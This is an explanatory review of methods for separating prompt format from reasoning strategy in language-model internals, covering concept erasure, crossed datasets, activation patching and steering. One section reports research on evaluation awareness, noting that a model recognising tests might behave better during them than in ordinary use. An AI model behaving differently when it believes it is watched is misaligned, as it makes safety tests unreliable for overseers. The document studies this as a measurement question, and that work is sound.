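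Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase source or language from ten embedding models. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose closest match was their true counterpart rose from 0.18 to 0.83. They also clustered congressional bills and newspaper articles and compared the clusters with 21 policy topics. Purity, the share of texts that belong to the main topic of their cluster, rose for all ten models, in one case from 0.38 to 0.55. But for executive orders and newspapers, one model's purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

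To check for damage, Fan and colleagues tested the adjusted embeddings on datasets and tasks from a standard retrieval benchmark that were not used to fit the erasure, and performance didn't fall. This is good evidence that the embeddings remained generally usable, though a broad benchmark could easily miss the loss of the specific content associated with a source.

Much of the success comes from the data, in which the same court decisions exist in several languages and every source covers many of the same policy topics. If all the German summaries had been about tax and all the French ones about crime, erasing language would also have erased the difference between tax and crime. Fan and colleagues assume in their mathematics that content and source are uncorrelated, and warn that erasure may distort the content if they are correlated.

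In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the nuisance variable, age, was related to the signal. They trained networks to detect high alcohol consumption from brain scans, using data in which drinking was correlated with age, and tested them on data in which it wasn't. These networks scored about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data (0.5 is chance). Erasing age with LEACE closed only a small part of that gap, while refitting the last layer with age as an additional predictor closed most of it.

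They also prove that erasure loses some of the scan's information about the outcome, because part of that information varies with age and a prediction uncorrelated with age has to drop it. Subtracting age after training has the further problem that the network has already learned to treat some of age's own effect as an effect of the scan, and the subtraction doesn't fully undo this.

Their remedy would be hard to use for format. It gives the classifier both the scan and the person's age, and it works only if the scan reveals age imperfectly. In simulations by Pfeuffer and colleagues, the estimated effect of the image never converged to its true value when the image encoded the confounder perfectly. A hidden state may well encode the number of options perfectly. Joint regression avoids this problem by predicting the hidden state from format and strategy, so only those two have to vary separately.

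### Weighting prompts by topic

Researchers can also change how much each prompt counts instead of altering the hidden states. In their study of toxic text, Fotouhi and colleagues adjusted for topic by choosing weights that removed the correlation between a prompt's topic and its embedding while staying as even as possible. They tested Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, and the spread of responsibility over more MLPs was clearer in Bloomz.

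The finding is tentative, as they acknowledge. They sorted the prompts into just three topics, and the share of toxic responses differed little between them, ranging from 6.6 to 8.7 percent in Bloomz and from 4.8 to 5.9 percent in Phi-3-mini. Topic predicts toxicity so weakly that confounding by topic can't have distorted the original result much, so it is unclear why the adjustment mattered. Disabling the MLPs they identified and checking whether toxicity falls would be a more direct test, which they leave for later work.

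Weighting also requires overlap. A prompt completely determines the model's activations, so a given pattern of activations may occur with only one prompt, which makes its weight extreme. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed the prompts and activations to make overlap more likely, and capped the most extreme 5 percent of values at each end.

### Taking the treatment out of the controls

Social scientists who study the effects of texts face the reverse of the format problem. To measure the effect of politeness, for example, they can use a comment's embedding to control for the rest of its content. But the embedding also encodes whether the comment is polite, so they can't compare polite and impolite comments that have the same embedding (a failure of overlap).

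Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, therefore regressed the embedding on the treatment and used the residuals as controls. They steered three language models to write 607,500 texts with more or less of a chosen feature, then compared the texts in the top and bottom fifths for that feature. They simulated the outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Estimates were much less biased with the residuals as controls than with the full embeddings.

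That test favored the method, because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so nothing the regression had removed could influence them. In real data, what the regression removes might affect the outcome. Suppose politeness raises approval by 2 points, polite comments are 10 words longer on average, and each word adds 0.1 points. A raw comparison gives a difference of 3 points. Controlling for length gives the right answer, 2. But if the researcher first regresses length on politeness, the residuals average zero in both groups. They no longer contain the 10-word difference, so controlling for them gives 3 again.

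Feldman and colleagues prove that this error is at most 2*Lδ*, where *δ* is how far the two groups still differ in their other features after the adjustment, and *L* is how strongly those features can affect the outcome. In the politeness example, the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 points, and the actual error is 1. The method is therefore safe when steering barely changes the rest of the text. This protection would not extend to a researcher who removed reasoning type from prompt embeddings and used the remainder to control for format on existing benchmarks, because the formats there differ a great deal.

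### Overlap and strategy labels

Every repair that keeps the strategy fails when format and strategy match perfectly. Within-strategy erasure has no second format to compare. SPLINCE would have to delete and preserve the same direction. Joint regression has no unique solution, and ridge regression obscures this by splitting the effect equally between the two variables. In the invented example, it would subtract half the signal from a pure strategy coordinate and half from a pure format coordinate, and a probe on either one would be right about 69 percent of the time. Neither result would show which coordinate holds the strategy, though either could be mistaken for a finding.

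A few exceptions are enough in theory, but in practice the estimate of *b* can be too imprecise. With 100 exceptions among the 2,000 prompts, its standard error is about 0.05. With 10, the standard error is about 0.16, and the estimate depends heavily on those 10 prompts. The Qwen3-14B data have no exceptions.

Researchers also need to know which strategy the model used, and a small share of wrong labels can do a lot of harm. Suppose 10 percent of the strategy labels in the example are wrong at random. Format then predicts the true strategy better than the label does, so the joint regression assigns most of the strategy's trace to format. It subtracts 0.67*F* from the pure strategy coordinate, where it should subtract nothing, and the probe's accuracy falls from 84.1 to 64.4 percent. An error rate of 10 percent is realistic. The two researchers who labelled responses by hand for Balepur and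 colleagues disagreed on 7 percent of the labels, and the labels they agreed on could still be wrong about what the model did internally.

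## Which experiments separate format from strategy?

Researchers can avoid most of the need to subtract format from model internals by building a dataset in which format varies independently of the behavior they are studying. They ask the same question in several formats, put several kinds of question into each format, and compare prompts that differ in only one respect. Because every combination of question type and format occurs, little statistical correction is needed.

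The clearest example so far comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognizes tests might behave better during them than in ordinary use, which would make safety tests unreliable. Several groups trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, and took the probes' success as evidence of awareness. But benchmark questions are also formatted differently from users' messages, so these probes, like the probes for reasoning type, may be detecting format instead.

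### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each combination of context and format.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (school mathematics) | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues | Users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

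Another model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. A standard probe was trained on only two of the sets, the benchmark questions and the original user messages, while a crossed probe was trained on all four. Those two sets had 1,076 prompts each, with similar lengths. The table shows how often each probe, applied to hidden states from layer 24, classified prompts as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
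|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output follows format almost perfectly. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone. The results were similar at every layer reported. Devbunova showed this without subtracting anything from the hidden states.

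The rewriting nearly hid the result. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer along with the question. With those answers present, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94 or 95 percent as tests.

### What did the crossed probe learn?

Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. This conclusion is much less certain than the finding that the standard probe failed, because three of the four cells rest on a single dataset or a single rewriting procedure, and the fourth on three well-known benchmarks. A probe could get the same scores by learning to recognize MuTual and the genuine benchmarks as one class, and ShareGPT and DeepSeek's rewrites as the other.

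The test couldn't expose this because it used a random fifth of the prompts from the same sets. A random split can also put a user's message in the training data and its rewritten version in the test data, both labeled "ordinary use".

The MuTual cell is the most doubtful. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, which removes the task that made the dialogue a test. It's hard to see how a model could identify such a line as part of an evaluation, so a score of 100 percent suggests that the probe detected the dataset. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the users' messages, because the length matching covered only the standard probe's two training sets.

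Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test, although both sources are benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful requests. This is some further evidence that the crossed probe learned to recognize sources. It isn't conclusive, because a harmful request from a benchmark can look just like one from a malicious user, and the model itself may not represent it as a test.

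The four sets can be divided into two pairs by context, by format, or diagonally, with benchmark questions and original user messages on one side and the other two sets on the other. A useful and easy control would be to train a linear probe on the diagonal division, which has no meaning. If context and format each added their own shift to the hidden state and nothing else differed, the four average hidden states would form a parallelogram, and no linear boundary could separate its opposite corners. But if each set also shifts the hidden state in its own way, the four averages no longer lie in one plane, and a linear boundary can divide them in any way. Success on the diagonal division would therefore show that source alone could account for the crossed probe's success.

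### Later work on evaluation awareness

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused the four sets but asked the models themselves whether each prompt was a test. In 32 model runs, the best AUROC was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Its score was near chance because it relied on format, not because it guessed. It was right on more than 90 percent of the test prompts in benchmark format and on almost none of the rewritten user messages.

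They also tested probes on ten Gemma models. The probes were trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts, so they could not memorize the four sources. At the best layer, their AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of dozens of layers. The averages over all layers were between 0.46 and 0.60.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal signal for testing that doesn't depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to as low as 33.8 percent. But the rewrites in that comparison added the same instruction to every prompt and left the original wording in place. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only word counts separates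 the "testing" items in the same dataset from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, because the "testing" items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests. The probe may have kept using those differences.

Noël also crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, all around identical text. Each of the 36 combinations gave a probe direction, and Noël tested whether larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher on it. Depending on the wording, the correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording and different questions. Holding the question text fixed is therefore not enough if each condition has just one wording. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, assuming that the models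 differ as much as published scores suggest.

The same paper gives a reason not to compare such scores with 0.5. Noël randomly flipped the labels used to build a published set of directions. The resulting directions were meaningless but still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, which measured distance from chance at the best layer.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted "a real user" with "an AI evaluator". The pairs were closely matched, so the probe had little opportunity to learn differences in source. The researchers then tested whether it could distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, but at several layers it did worse than chance, most often in the Olmo models. These test prompts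 still differ in source, and a direction can score either dataset higher for reasons unrelated to testing.

### Crossed data for reasoning

For reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues suggest probing for subtypes within one benchmark, such as the different kinds of logic problem in LogiQA. That would remove the differences between benchmarks, but a benchmark of deduction problems can't show whether a model treats deduction and abduction differently.

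Researchers can write abductive and deductive problems in the same format. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) contains 216 of each, built from the same sets of terms. A deductive problem might state that all swans are white and that these birds are swans, and conclude that these birds are white. The abductive version swaps the last two statements, and proposes that these birds are swans because they are white. The two versions have nearly the same length, layout and vocabulary. The dataset is limited to short syllogisms, and it labels only the intended reasoning type, so a researcher would still need to find out what the model did.

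In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used the same layout for every prompt and labelled strategy from the model's behavior. Each prompt shows the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, gives an output, and asks for inputs that would produce it. A model can work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled each response, and Pang and Wang checked its labels against manual ones.

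Pang and Wang trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on these puzzles and used linear probes to predict which strategy a response would follow. The probes beat their baseline even before the model had written any reasoning (*p* < 0.001). Some functions lead to enumeration more often than others, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the function. They therefore shuffled the labels only among puzzles with the same function and the same test set, so that the baseline could use the same shortcut. For a second model, trained on a wider mix of puzzles, this baseline was 76 percent, so comparing the probes with 50 percent would have been badly misleading. Puzzles with the same function can still differ in difficulty, for example because one output is longer, so the probes may partly have detected difficulty.

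To combine these ideas, a researcher could take 200 deductive and 200 abductive problems that make sense with or without answer options, write each one both ways, and label every response by its steps. A response to an open question would count as elimination if the model proposes candidate answers itself and rules them out.

| Cell | Intended type | Format | Eliminates | Derives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
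| A | Deductive | Options | 150 | 50 |
| B | Deductive | Open | 50 | 150 |
| C | Abductive | Options | 170 | 30 |
| D | Abductive | Open | 70 | 130 |

Each question about the model now has its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does format change the strategy? | A with B, and C with D, problem by problem |
| Does the type of problem change the strategy? | A with C, and B with D |
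| Does a probe detect strategy or only format? | Eliminations with derivations inside each cell |
| Does the model represent a strategy in the same way in both formats? | Train the probe on A and C, test it on B and D |
| Do the hidden states reflect the type of problem apart from strategy? | Eliminations in A with eliminations in C |

Format changes the rate of elimination by 50 percentage points for both problem types, and problem type changes it by 10 points in both formats. Because each problem appears in both formats, the researcher can also count how often the model switches strategy. Suppose that when the options are removed, the model switches from elimination to derivation on 110 of 200 deductive problems and from derivation to elimination on 10. The net change is 100 problems, but the strategy differed on 120. Some of those would also differ between two runs of the same prompt,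 so the researcher should run each version several times.

A probe that detects only format would predict the strategy correctly on 75 percent of the 800 prompts but would do no better than chance within a single cell.

The last two comparisons need more care. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions may fail on open questions because it learned a format-specific trace of elimination, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks the strategy there. Keeping only prompts where the model uses elimination can also mislead, because the type of problem affects which prompts are kept. The deductive problems that remain may be harder than the abductive ones, and the probe may pick up difficulty instead of type.

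### Holding out whole sources and formats

Crossing two formats doesn't stop a probe from memorizing sources or templates. Researchers can check for this by leaving whole sources out of training, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did with exam subjects.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to test whether probes for malicious prompts work on datasets absent from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was held out. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the label right by recognizing the dataset, and a classifier identified the dataset with up to 96.6 percent accuracy. The gap between ordinary and held-out testing was also present in datasets with a real mix of both classes, where it was 12.5 points. Fomin also tried projecting out a subspace,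 reweighting the prompts and balancing the classes, but none of these closed the gap.

A single held-out source isn't enough, because results vary widely between sources. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), which used 29 datasets, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Holding out sources also doesn't stop a probe from learning a shortcut; it only lowers the probe's score for relying on one. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), on probes for language learners' proficiency, points out that the probe can still learn a shortcut from exam topics in training.

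If each source supplies only one type of reasoning, the researcher needs at least four sources per type to get a significant result from shuffling the labels of whole sources. There are 70 ways to assign two labels to eight sources, with four sources per label. Swapping the two labels everywhere gives the same accuracy, so only 35 of these assignments are distinct, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three sources per type, it is 1/10. Sources that contain both types, like the syllogisms, avoid this limit because the researcher can shuffle labels within each one.

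A probe trained on lettered options and open questions should also be tested on formats it wasn't trained on, such as options written into a sentence or a new template.

### Telling the model which strategy to use

Researchers can also keep the format the same and instruct the model to use a particular strategy. In a small, informal experiment posted online in 2026, someone asked Llama 3.2 3B to explain everyday topics, such as why the sky is blue, in five ways, including analogy, plain step-by-step exposition and Socratic questioning. The model was told to write flowing prose every time. A classifier trained on internal measurements, such as attention patterns, identified the requested approach on unseen topics about 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

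A classifier based on word frequencies did almost as well as the one based on model internals, at about 68 percent, so the prose rule didn't make the texts alike. In a later analysis that first transformed the features, the word-frequency classifier dropped to 14 percent and the internals classifier reached 78 percent. But the word-frequency classifier had badly overfitted its training data, so its low score doesn't show that the text lacked the information.

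The instructions are a bigger problem. Every approach had its own system prompt, and the tests on unseen topics reused the same five prompts, so the classifier could have learned to recognize the prompts. The experimenter tried to rule this out by pairing the Socratic system prompt with a later request for plain exposition. The internal measurements then looked like those for ordinary exposition, so the classifier wasn't just detecting the system prompt, but it may have been detecting the later request. The experiment also used only one small model and few responses, including 18 for the Socratic approach.

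A stronger version would use many wordings of each instruction, hold some of them out, and label what the model did. Models often don't comply, as Zhang and colleagues found with Phi-4, and those failures let a researcher compare different strategies under the same instruction.

### What else changes when a question is reformatted?

Removing the options usually makes a question harder, and difficulty can change the strategy by itself. The first model in the study by Pang and Wang used derivation on 85 percent of puzzles like those in its training, but on fewer than half in three harder sets, though the prompt's layout was the same. So the 50-point difference between cells A and B might exist because listing options leads the model to use elimination, or because open questions are harder. Both are effects of format, but they lead to different predictions about new formats.

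Researchers can vary difficulty within each format, for instance by adding premises, and measure how much that alone changes the model's strategy. Keeping only the problems that the model solves in both formats is not enough, because success depends partly on strategy.

Rewriting prompts can also cause unintended changes. Nayan and colleagues had a model write three neutral paraphrases of each prompt and used the best one, but accuracy still fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. DeepSeek's stray answers strongly affected the standard probe. A sensible precaution is to pass every prompt through the same rewriter, including those already in the desired format, so that traces of the rewriter don't appear in only one cell.

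### What balanced data can hide

In a crossed dataset, format doesn't predict whether a message is a test, but in ordinary use it may predict this well. Suppose a model treats multiple-choice questions, and nothing else, as tests, and that 95 percent of tests but only 5 percent of users' messages are multiple choice. The model is right 95 percent of the time on an even mix of the two. On crossed data it is right half the time, and a researcher who reports only that average might conclude that the model can't recognize tests.

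Some models seem to work this way. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to decide whether prompts were tests and explain why, then had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as made-up names. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60 percent did. A model's stated reason may not be the real one, but the pattern fits Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers to the crossed prompts.

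The standard probe may have been right about the rewritten messages, since a four-option question with no other context probably is a test. Those prompts count as ordinary use only because of where their content came from.

Researchers should therefore report results for each cell and also run the original benchmarks. In the invented experiment, problem type changes the rate of elimination by only 10 points, but the rate would differ by 40 points between a deduction benchmark that always lists options and an abduction benchmark that never does.

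## Does format act through an internal state?

Researchers can test whether format changes a model's strategy through an internal state by copying that state from one run into another. They run the multiple-choice version of a question, replace a hidden state with the one from the open version, and check whether the model stops eliminating options. Subtracting format from a probe's data can't test this, because the model never uses the subtracted data. In the closest experiments so far, researchers changed models' answers by copying hidden states between runs or shifting them, but they mostly measured accuracy, not strategy.

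### The indirect effect of format

Researchers call this replacement activation patching and interpret it with mediation analysis, which also defines natural direct effects. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of work on model internals, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define a component's indirect effect as the change in some measure of the output when the component is given a different value but the input stays the same. The effect is "natural" if the new value is the one the component would have had with a different input, instead of zero or random noise.

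Here the measure is the share of responses that use elimination. Take the 200 invented deductive problems from the crossed experiment, where the model eliminates on 75 percent of the multiple-choice versions and 25 percent of the open ones. The total effect of format is 50 percentage points. Suppose patching gives these results:

| Prompt | State taken from | Responses that eliminate |
|---|---|---|
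| Options | Options | 75% |
| Options | Open | 35% |
| Open | Options | 45% |
| Open | Open | 25% |

With the options still in the prompt, giving the model the state from the open version lowers elimination by

75 − 35 = 40 points,

which is the natural indirect effect. The other 10 points of the total reach the strategy by some other route. For example, the model can look back at the list of options while it writes its response.

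Patching in the other direction raises elimination by only 45 − 25 = 20 points. This makes sense, because a state that favors elimination can do less when there is no list to eliminate from. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the two results an interaction. They calculate it from all four runs, which here gives

75 − 45 − 35 + 25 = 20 points.

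The 20-point effect is the "natural indirect effect" under Pearl's original definition, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues use that name for the 40-point effect and call the 20-point one "pure". A researcher should therefore report both effects and say which prompt the model was running on for each.

The position of the patch matters too. Attention in these models carries information only forward, so if the options follow the question, the hidden states for the question are identical in both versions and patching them does nothing. The researcher has to patch later positions where both prompts contain the same text, such as a closing instruction. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that probes can tell which option will win right after the model has processed the final option, while the corresponding letter appears closer to where the model gives its answer.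 A patch at the last token may therefore come too late, changing the letter without changing how the model chose the option.

Replacing every hidden state of the prompt would produce the full 50 points but would show only that the prompt affects the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore look for the smallest part of the network that accounts for the behavior.

### Strategy, format or neither?

An indirect effect of 40 points doesn't show whether the state carries format, strategy or both. The two versions of a problem differ in format and usually in strategy, so the patch transfers whatever the state holds about each. To separate the two, a researcher can write several wordings of each problem in each format and record which strategy the model uses on each. The patched run always starts from a multiple-choice wording that leads to elimination, and the researcher varies the run that supplies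 the state. The table shows whether the model should stop eliminating.

| What the state carries | State from an open prompt, model derives | State from an open prompt, model eliminates | State from a prompt with options, model derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Format, which later layers use to choose the strategy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Format, with no effect on strategy | No | No | No |
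| Neither | No | No | No |

The bottom two rows look the same here, but a probe for format would succeed on the state in only one of them. Real results will probably be mixtures, so the sizes of the changes matter.

If the internal state carries format and later layers use it to choose the strategy, the trace of the option list is part of the mechanism. Subtracting that trace as a confound would remove what makes the model eliminate options.

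The researcher should also patch in a state from another multiple-choice wording on which the model eliminates options. This should change very little. If the model switches strategy or its text becomes incoherent, the patching itself is causing damage.

Different wordings are necessary because a given prompt always produces the same hidden state at its last token. If the model samples its words at random and uses elimination in half of its responses to one prompt, the state before the first word is the same in all of them. At most, that state can encode a tendency toward elimination.

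### Erasing format while the model runs

Amnesic probing uses much the same arithmetic as residualization but applies it while the model is running. Residualization subtracts format from a probe's data after the run has finished, so it can change the probe's score but not the model's response or strategy. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a property from the hidden state and let the rest of the model continue from the altered state. If the output changes, the model was using something that the erasure removed.

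Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), using BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what remained. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

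| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after erasure | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than deleting dimensions at random, so BERT was probably using it. A probe could find the starts of phrases quite well, but erasing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by the last layer. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, because the erasure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful.

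To apply this to format, a researcher would erase the trace of the option list while the model answers multiple-choice prompts, then label the strategy of each response. If the model still eliminates options, elimination doesn't depend on the trace at that layer, though it may have depended on it earlier. If the model stops, elimination depended on either the trace or something correlated with it. Erasing format can also remove a correlated strategy, just as residualization does, so the researcher should erase only the direction that separates the formats among responses that use the same strategy.

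Elazar and colleagues checked whether erasing a property also removed other information. They gave the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. This fully restored word-prediction accuracy when they had erased part of speech, but raised it to only 73.8 percent when they had erased grammatical relations, so the second erasure had removed more than the property itself.

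Another weakness of erasure is that it creates states with no format, which no prompt would produce because every prompt either lists options or doesn't. A patch from the open version at least uses a state that the model produces by itself.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared erasing a property with switching it to its other value. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the edit was meant to preserve information about the other noun ("keys"). Separate probes measured how fully each edit changed the target (completeness) and how well it preserved the information about the other noun (selectivity), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows results for three of the six methods at BERT's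 last layer, each at its best settings.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the property along linear directions (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Switch its value along the same directions (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Switch its value using a nonlinear probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Stronger edits were more complete but less selective. Nonlinear switching was more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and linear switching in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the low completeness of erasure may partly come from the measurement, because the probes were not trained on erased states and may have made confident predictions on them anyway.

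If the erasure of format is incomplete, the model can still use what remains of the option list, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that format has no effect on strategy. An unselective erasure may disrupt the strategy directly, and the researcher may mistake that disruption for an effect of format.

### Moving states between prompts

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompts for the same multiple-choice question. One told the model to reason step by step and pick the correct options, and the other told it to pick the wrong ones. The researchers added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt, then swapped its hidden states between the two runs over a range of layers. The table shows how often the model identified the right answer before and after the swap, on 17 MMLU subjects and a set of Chinese medical questions.

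| Model and questions | Prompt asks for correct options | Prompt asks for wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

The swap turned some wrong answers into right ones and a smaller number of right answers into wrong ones. Replacing the token's state with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more, while swapping the state of the last ordinary token barely changed them. So the contents of the swapped state affect the answer.

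It's much less clear that the state carries a strategy. If it held the instruction to look for wrong options, moving it into the other prompt should make the model name wrong options, and accuracy should fall. But accuracy rose whichever way the state was moved. A simpler explanation is that each state carries some information about the answer, and the swap lets the model combine two attempts. Voting over the answers from the two framings gave Qwen 80.2 percent on the medical questions, almost the same as the 80.3 percent after a swap.

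Gao and colleagues reply that a vote between the swapped runs did better still, at 81.6 percent, a difference of about 14 questions out of 1,015. A useful control would take the state from a different wording of the *same* instruction. If that raised accuracy just as much, the framing would explain little of the gain.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found larger effects. They ran each question with two instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for just the answer. They then patched each hidden state from the step-by-step response into the last token of the answer-only prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, 17 percent of these states led the model to the correct answer.

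For each question, they averaged the states that worked and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They rotated the model's hidden state to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length, before the model began its direct answer. The table shows results averaged over 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
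| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Direct prompt, average direction for the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The accuracy figures need a lot of caution because the researchers used the correct answer to build each direction. They sorted the states by whether patching them in produced that answer, and a state from late in the response might simply contain it. The control has the same problem, since the researchers chose its states because they failed to produce the answer. Rotating toward the average of those states lowered accuracy to 9 percent on Llama.

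The change in what the model wrote is more relevant to strategy. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama began writing short calculations, using 39 tokens on average, although the instruction not to show steps was still in the prompt. This is some evidence that a hidden state can change how a model works without a change in the prompt. The average direction for a task also made responses longer, but not more accurate. It may have carried a tendency to write more, while the information that helped was specific to each question. To test for a strategy, a researcher would sort the states by the steps they lead to, without using the correct answer.

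### Steering toward reasoning or recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that switches models between reasoning and recalling facts. They took the average hidden state at the end of reasoning questions and subtracted the average for recall questions. GPT-4o sorted the questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and the other questions got their labels from their datasets.

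The direction doesn't seem to depend only on format, because it separated reasoning from recall within MMLU-Pro, where every question is multiple choice. It may still depend on subject matter, since calculations in physics look different from questions about history.

They then steered four models, adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. On the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2 to 44.7 percent, but many other gains were only a point or two. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the models switched from recall to reasoning, because steering might also have helped these base models give an answer in the expected form.

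Another result comes closer to testing strategy. Hong and colleagues compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems so that a memorized answer no longer works. Steering away from reasoning hurt performance more on the altered problems. We would expect this if the models had memorized some of the originals, but the altered problems may also be harder and so more sensitive to any disturbance.

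They also picked 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose hidden states lay on the opposite side from their label. Steering toward the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. Accuracy started at 0, so it couldn't have fallen, and any push that changed answers might have corrected some. In the Qwen3-14B study, random pushes corrected almost a third of the errors tested.

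### What should a random direction control for?

A random-direction control estimates how much the output changes just from disturbing the hidden state. The researcher adds many random vectors, one at a time, at the same layer and position and with the same length as the targeted vector, then compares their effects with the targeted vector's effect. If the intervention deletes directions instead of adding one, the control should delete the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did.

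Beating random directions is still fairly weak evidence that a direction represents a strategy. In a hidden state with 5,120 numbers, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about

1 / √5,120 ≈ 0.014.

A random push therefore moves the state along a direction the model uses only about 1.4 percent as far as an equally large push in that direction would. A direction that represents topic or difficulty, and not a strategy, could easily have more effect than random ones.

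Researchers should therefore add controls that resemble the real direction more closely. They could shuffle the strategy labels and take the difference between the two resulting groups, which gives a direction based on ordinary variation among prompts. They could also use a real difference that shouldn't affect strategy, such as one between two topics. All these pushes should have the same length and leave the text coherent, because a push that produces nonsense doesn't show how a milder one would affect strategy.

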